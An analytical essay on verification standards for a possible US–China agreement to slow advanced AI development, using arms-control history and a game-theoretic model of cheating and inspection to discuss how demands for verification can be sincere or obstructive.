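Daley takes the first half of his argument from Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They model two states, one of which might secretly build a weapon while the other monitors it. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the first state has no reason to cheat in secret if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that the secret work succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors notice unfinished work in that period. *G* is the gain from success, *k* is the cost of the work, and *S* is the benefit of the agreement, which the cheating side loses if the other side finds out, either because monitors catch the work or because the finished weapon appears.

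Suppose the work has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period and costs 0.5, and the cheater would lose 10 if discovered. If success is worth 30, a 17 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. The required chance rises to 50 per cent if success is worth 60, and to 94 per cent if it is worth 100.

Inspections can also reveal too much. If the monitoring state learns enough about its rival's weaknesses, it would rather exploit them than keep the agreement. A deal that depends on inspections is therefore possible only if they can reveal enough to deter cheating without revealing that much. In the model, deterrence never requires certainty, because a state that benefits from an agreement has something to lose by breaking it. A legislator who insists on certainty is asking for more than is needed, and possibly for more than the other country can safely accept.

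Iraq in the 1990s shows how badly the two requirements can conflict. To confirm that Saddam Hussein had given up his forbidden weapons, inspectors needed to see his palaces and the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him from coups. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which senior American officials took as a sign that it still had weapons to hide. A government that refuses inspection and a senator who demands it can therefore both have honest reasons.

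Careful design can reduce the conflict. Under the 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors at a Soviet factory used a sensor that could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that domestic fights over verification result mostly from this trade-off. In their view, hawks are hard to satisfy because the other country cannot safely allow the inspections that would reassure them. That would clear many treaty opponents of bad faith, but it does not fit every case. The Reagan White House turned down a proposal for seismic stations in the Soviet Union even though Moscow had already let a private American group install some. Some senators wanted the United States to remain free to test, so no inspection could have satisfied them.

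The trade-off is more severe for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied how a technology's mix of civilian and military uses affects cooperation, and Daley borrows their comparison of missiles with biological weapons. A missile silo is large, fixed and easy to recognise, whereas a fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon. Daley puts AI data centres somewhere in between, because they are as easy to spot as a silo but, as with a fermenter, it is hard to tell what they are being used for.

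### What opponents have said so far

The loop depends on people who use doubts about verification to demand stricter verification. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies were calling for slower development, and American politicians had to respond.

President Trump wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) took to mean that he still opposed restrictions. He also called the fear of AI a hoax and told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold the companies accountable but stay ahead of China. Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’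 is not real conflict* (2026), in China's state-run *Global Times*, cites Reuters for Johnson's and Bessent's remarks.

None of these objections is about verification. Trump, Johnson and Bessent say openly that they want the United States to win the AI race, and perfect inspections would not change that.

Some members of Congress are open to limits on AI. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead" (*Companies warn AI needs to be reined in*, 2026). In December, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called for an immediate pause on advanced AI development (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*).

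The companies' reservations have also been mainly strategic. In a paper on competition with China, Anthropic wrote that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in September but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

Chinese commentators have objected to American motives. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reported that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. If he is right, negotiations could fail even if every verification problem were solved.

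Analysts, rather than opponents, have come closest to claiming that verification is impossible. Chatham House, a London institute, writes that China "cannot accept" verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It adds that the United States has no incentive to limit its industry by treaty, and that companies have commercial reasons to resist costly checks.

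No government, legislator or company is clearly known to have demanded unattainable verification in order to block an AI agreement, though someone may have done so less publicly. Today's best-known opponents do not need a pretext, because they can say that they want to beat China, and no treaty is close enough that they need another argument.

That could change, because a pretext is most useful to people whose real reason is unpopular. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. After a serious accident, a politician might find it awkward to argue that winning the AI race matters more than limits, and much easier to say that China would cheat. If someone who had argued only about winning the race in 2026 began to demand near-perfect inspections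 once a treaty became popular, people could reasonably doubt that verification was the main objection.

A demand for full access to model weights would deserve particular suspicion. If Chatham House is right, China would refuse it, and American companies would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors examining their weights. Nixon made a similar demand in 1970 when he made on-site inspection a condition of a ban on multiple warheads. Anyone who insists on access to weights should at least explain why encrypted checks would not be enough.

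Others ask for verification because they want an agreement to work. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint makes sense for each country only if it is confident enough that the other is restrained too. She also proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, so her condition is part of a plan for a deal.

### Asking for the details first

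Critics of a treaty sometimes also demand that its supporters spell out its exact terms before anyone negotiates. They might ask which chips it would cover, where the limits would be and what would happen to existing models.

One reply is that negotiators rarely have the answers when talks begin. Governments usually start from a shared aim and learn during the talks what each side can accept. The nuclear powers broadly agreed that they wanted to avoid nuclear war, and over several decades they made separate agreements on testing, the spread of weapons and the size of arsenals. Many treaties also include ways to update technical rules later. An unclear aim is a greater danger than missing details. Governments began work on a pandemic treaty in 2021 without agreeing on what it was for, and the result contained few firm commitments.

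The reply is right about when talks can begin, but a treaty can still fail because of details its negotiators leave open. The 1972 agreement did not define a "heavy" missile, and the test ban did not define a nuclear explosion. Both omissions caused trouble later. Supporters can reasonably leave the exact limits to negotiations, but they should not ask a legislature to approve a text in which those limits are still vague.

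The demand for details is also much easier to meet than a demand for certainty. Scher and colleagues have already published a full draft agreement with proposed thresholds, so critics can object to that draft but can no longer say that none exists.

### The sceptics' best case

The strongest reason to demand strict verification is that a lead in AI might be decisive. Daley concedes that his argument assumes neither country expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. If a country expects this and is ahead, even advance warning is against its interests, because warning helps the rival catch up. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a decisive lead means a very large *G*, and a quick project means a higher λ. Both raise the minimum level of monitoring.

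One country's lead in AI may also be short. Scher and colleagues, who support a halt, estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If an agreement held both countries at roughly the same level, a secret project would not need many years to get ahead.

Quick detection matters more for AI than for missiles because software is easy to copy. Inspectors who find an illegal missile can watch its owner destroy it, as they did under the 1987 treaty, but if they find an illegally trained model, they cannot know how many copies exist. Daley observes that finding out after training has finished provides information but does not serve as a warning.

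The sceptics can add that no rival states have ever tried such an inspection system. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a supporter of the proposed treaty acknowledged that some of its verification methods might not be feasible. A limit on training may also miss the danger altogether, because developers can make a finished model more capable by giving it more computation to reason with when it answers.

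Coe and Vaynman argue that if monitoring were perfect and revealed no other secrets, a deal would be possible however tempting it was to cheat. The honest state would learn of the cheating at once and could respond as quickly as it would have without a deal. But no AI monitoring system is anywhere near perfect. A country that has paused may also respond more slowly than one that never stopped, since its researchers may have moved to other work.

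A further problem is that even flawless inspections in the United States and China would not show what other countries were doing. MIRI, the institute where Scher works, replies that a coalition including both countries could control nearly all advanced chips and the machines that make them. Under its plan, a country that raced ahead with AI anyway would face sanctions, then cyberattacks and, in extreme cases, the destruction of its hardware. These threats would probably deter a small country, but carrying them out against a nuclear power would be far more dangerous.

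A person who believes all this could sincerely demand much better monitoring than anyone has yet built. Observers could judge that sincerity by whether the person supported the research and trials needed to build it.

### How the politics differ from 1999

When the Senate rejected the test ban, its opponents had a finished text to attack and needed only 34 votes to block it. Opponents of an AI agreement would start from a different position.

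| | Test ban in 1999 | AI agreement in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Signed and before the Senate | No official draft |
| Who would give something up | Mainly weapons laboratories and the armed forces | Some of the world's richest companies, as well as armed forces |
| Shared technical evidence | Decades of seismology and a partly built network | Designs that nobody has proved at scale |
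| Votes needed in Congress | Two-thirds of the Senate | Perhaps none |

The money involved is far greater. Chatham House cites industry estimates that the largest cloud computing companies would spend $527 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. These companies also employ many of the people who best understand how to monitor a data centre. If a company says a check is technically impossible, a government may struggle to tell whether that is true.

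Opinion within the AI companies is divided, however. The Washington research group IFP notes that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. The weapons scientists who spoke publicly about the test ban in 1999 were also divided, but no comparable number of laboratory staff campaigned for limits on their own work.

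A president could try to avoid the Senate's two-thirds rule, as Obama did with the Iran deal. But an agreement that may not outlast an election gives China less reason to open its data centres. The argument over verification standards would also move from the Senate floor to intelligence agencies and company offices, where the public would find it much harder to follow.

Political attitudes can change quickly in either direction. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible between rivals. Rivals that expect each other to cheat may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive inspections. Gorbachev's rise to power had that effect on the missile talks. Chinese or American refusals in 2026 are therefore weak evidence about what either country might accept in 2030.

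### Safeguards against a moving standard

Daley wants to slow the loop but does not think anyone can break it completely. His first proposal, aimed at the fear of spying, is to let the inspected country check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile intelligence service. It also would not limit what that service could learn from satellites and its own spies.

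Governments could set a verification standard before anyone drafts a treaty by specifying the smallest undeclared training run that monitors must detect, how likely they must be to detect it, and how soon. Any later demand for a stricter standard would then be easy to recognize. The numbers would matter more than the general wording, because in 1999 Jon Kyl, who opposed the nuclear test ban, used the same general wording as many of its supporters.

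The next Congress could depart from even precise numbers, and more efficient training would give honest people good reasons to change them. MIRI proposes letting a technical body adjust thresholds immediately when waiting would be dangerous, with the change lasting 30 days unless the treaty's council objected. This would help the rules keep up with advances in training, but senators might reasonably hesitate to approve limits that officials could tighten without Senate approval.

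Daley's model for joint trials is the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body of seismologists that spent two decades developing and testing methods later used in the test ban's monitoring system. The group began work long before governments were ready to negotiate the treaty. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* recommends the same approach and cites the Vela research programme and the joint nuclear experiments of 1988, both of which helped narrow the disputes of their time.

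AI researchers do not have two decades. Daley suggests short rounds of testing, perhaps starting with separate exercises in each country. IFP wants the US government to use its new dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Shih and colleagues, who include researchers from both countries, have begun to examine what the two countries could check together. The September summit set up a channel for AI incidents but produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

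Trials can fail by being too easy, since equipment that works in a cooperative data centre may not work against an operator who is trying to cheat. Trials can also become a way to delay, which is how some of Reagan's officials used the argument over measuring Soviet tests. Setting a deadline and promising in advance what would follow a successful trial would make delay harder. The Senate voted down the test ban even though the Group of Scientific Experts had finished its work by then, so shared evidence does not guarantee political support.

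Teams could try to defeat a monitoring system and then publish how often they succeeded, with an error range. Daley wants them to agree beforehand on what kinds of cheating to try, disclose who paid for the work and let others repeat it. If the details would help a cheat, a panel that both sides trust could keep the methods secret and release only the conclusions.

An error range covers only the tricks that someone thought to test, and the Geneva experts of 1958 had not thought of muffled explosions. Opponents can also quote an honest range against the people who publish it, as Kay Bailey Hutchison used William Cohen's candour to argue against the test ban. Supporters would lose much more, though, if they were tempted to hide the uncertainty and it came out during a debate.

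Countries could phase in limits by first declaring large training runs, then testing inspections, and accepting binding limits only once the inspections worked. Scher and colleagues also suggest building up to their full agreement in stages. Early stages need less monitoring because a country would gain less from a single violation. Coe and Vaynman likewise argue that a country allowed 100 nuclear weapons has less to gain from hiding one than a country allowed none.

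But each new phase gives opponents another chance to object, and the first phase may become permanent. The 1974 limit on nuclear tests was supposed to be a step towards a complete ban, yet the United States and the Soviet Union were still arguing over how to measure the tests 14 years later. Delay could be especially harmful for AI because better algorithms and more widely available chips would make cheating easier to hide. Monitoring might stop working by the time countries had built enough trust.

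### When supporters set the standard too low

Supporters of a treaty are tempted to do the opposite and choose a standard because they know the monitoring can meet it. A low standard may sound strict. Suppose a treaty requires a 90 per cent chance of detecting an illegal training run within 30 days. If the chance of detection is the same every day, a run that takes ten days has a 46 per cent chance of producing a model before anyone detects it, and officials could still truthfully report that the system met its target.

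People who say that limits on AI can be verified can also describe hopes as facts. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) says that countries can limit advanced AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. That may become true, but the Oxford study led by Harack concluded in 2025 that such verification was not yet possible inside data centres.

Once a treaty is in force, its defenders may be reluctant to admit that someone is breaking it. NIPP (2026), an American institute sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington usually avoids acting on violations to protect negotiations, and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The Krasnoyarsk radar supports this complaint, but in the same decade Washington accused the Soviet Union, on poor evidence, of oversized nuclear tests. An independent panel that published its findings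 on a fixed schedule would make it harder to ignore violations or make unfounded accusations.

Governments that dislike inspections may also prefer promises that nobody can check. In November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that humans must stay in control of major military decisions involving AI, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side explained how this would work. The promise could be useful if it leads to clearer rules. But neither country has said what would count as breaking it, and a general on either side could let software choose targets without the other side finding out.
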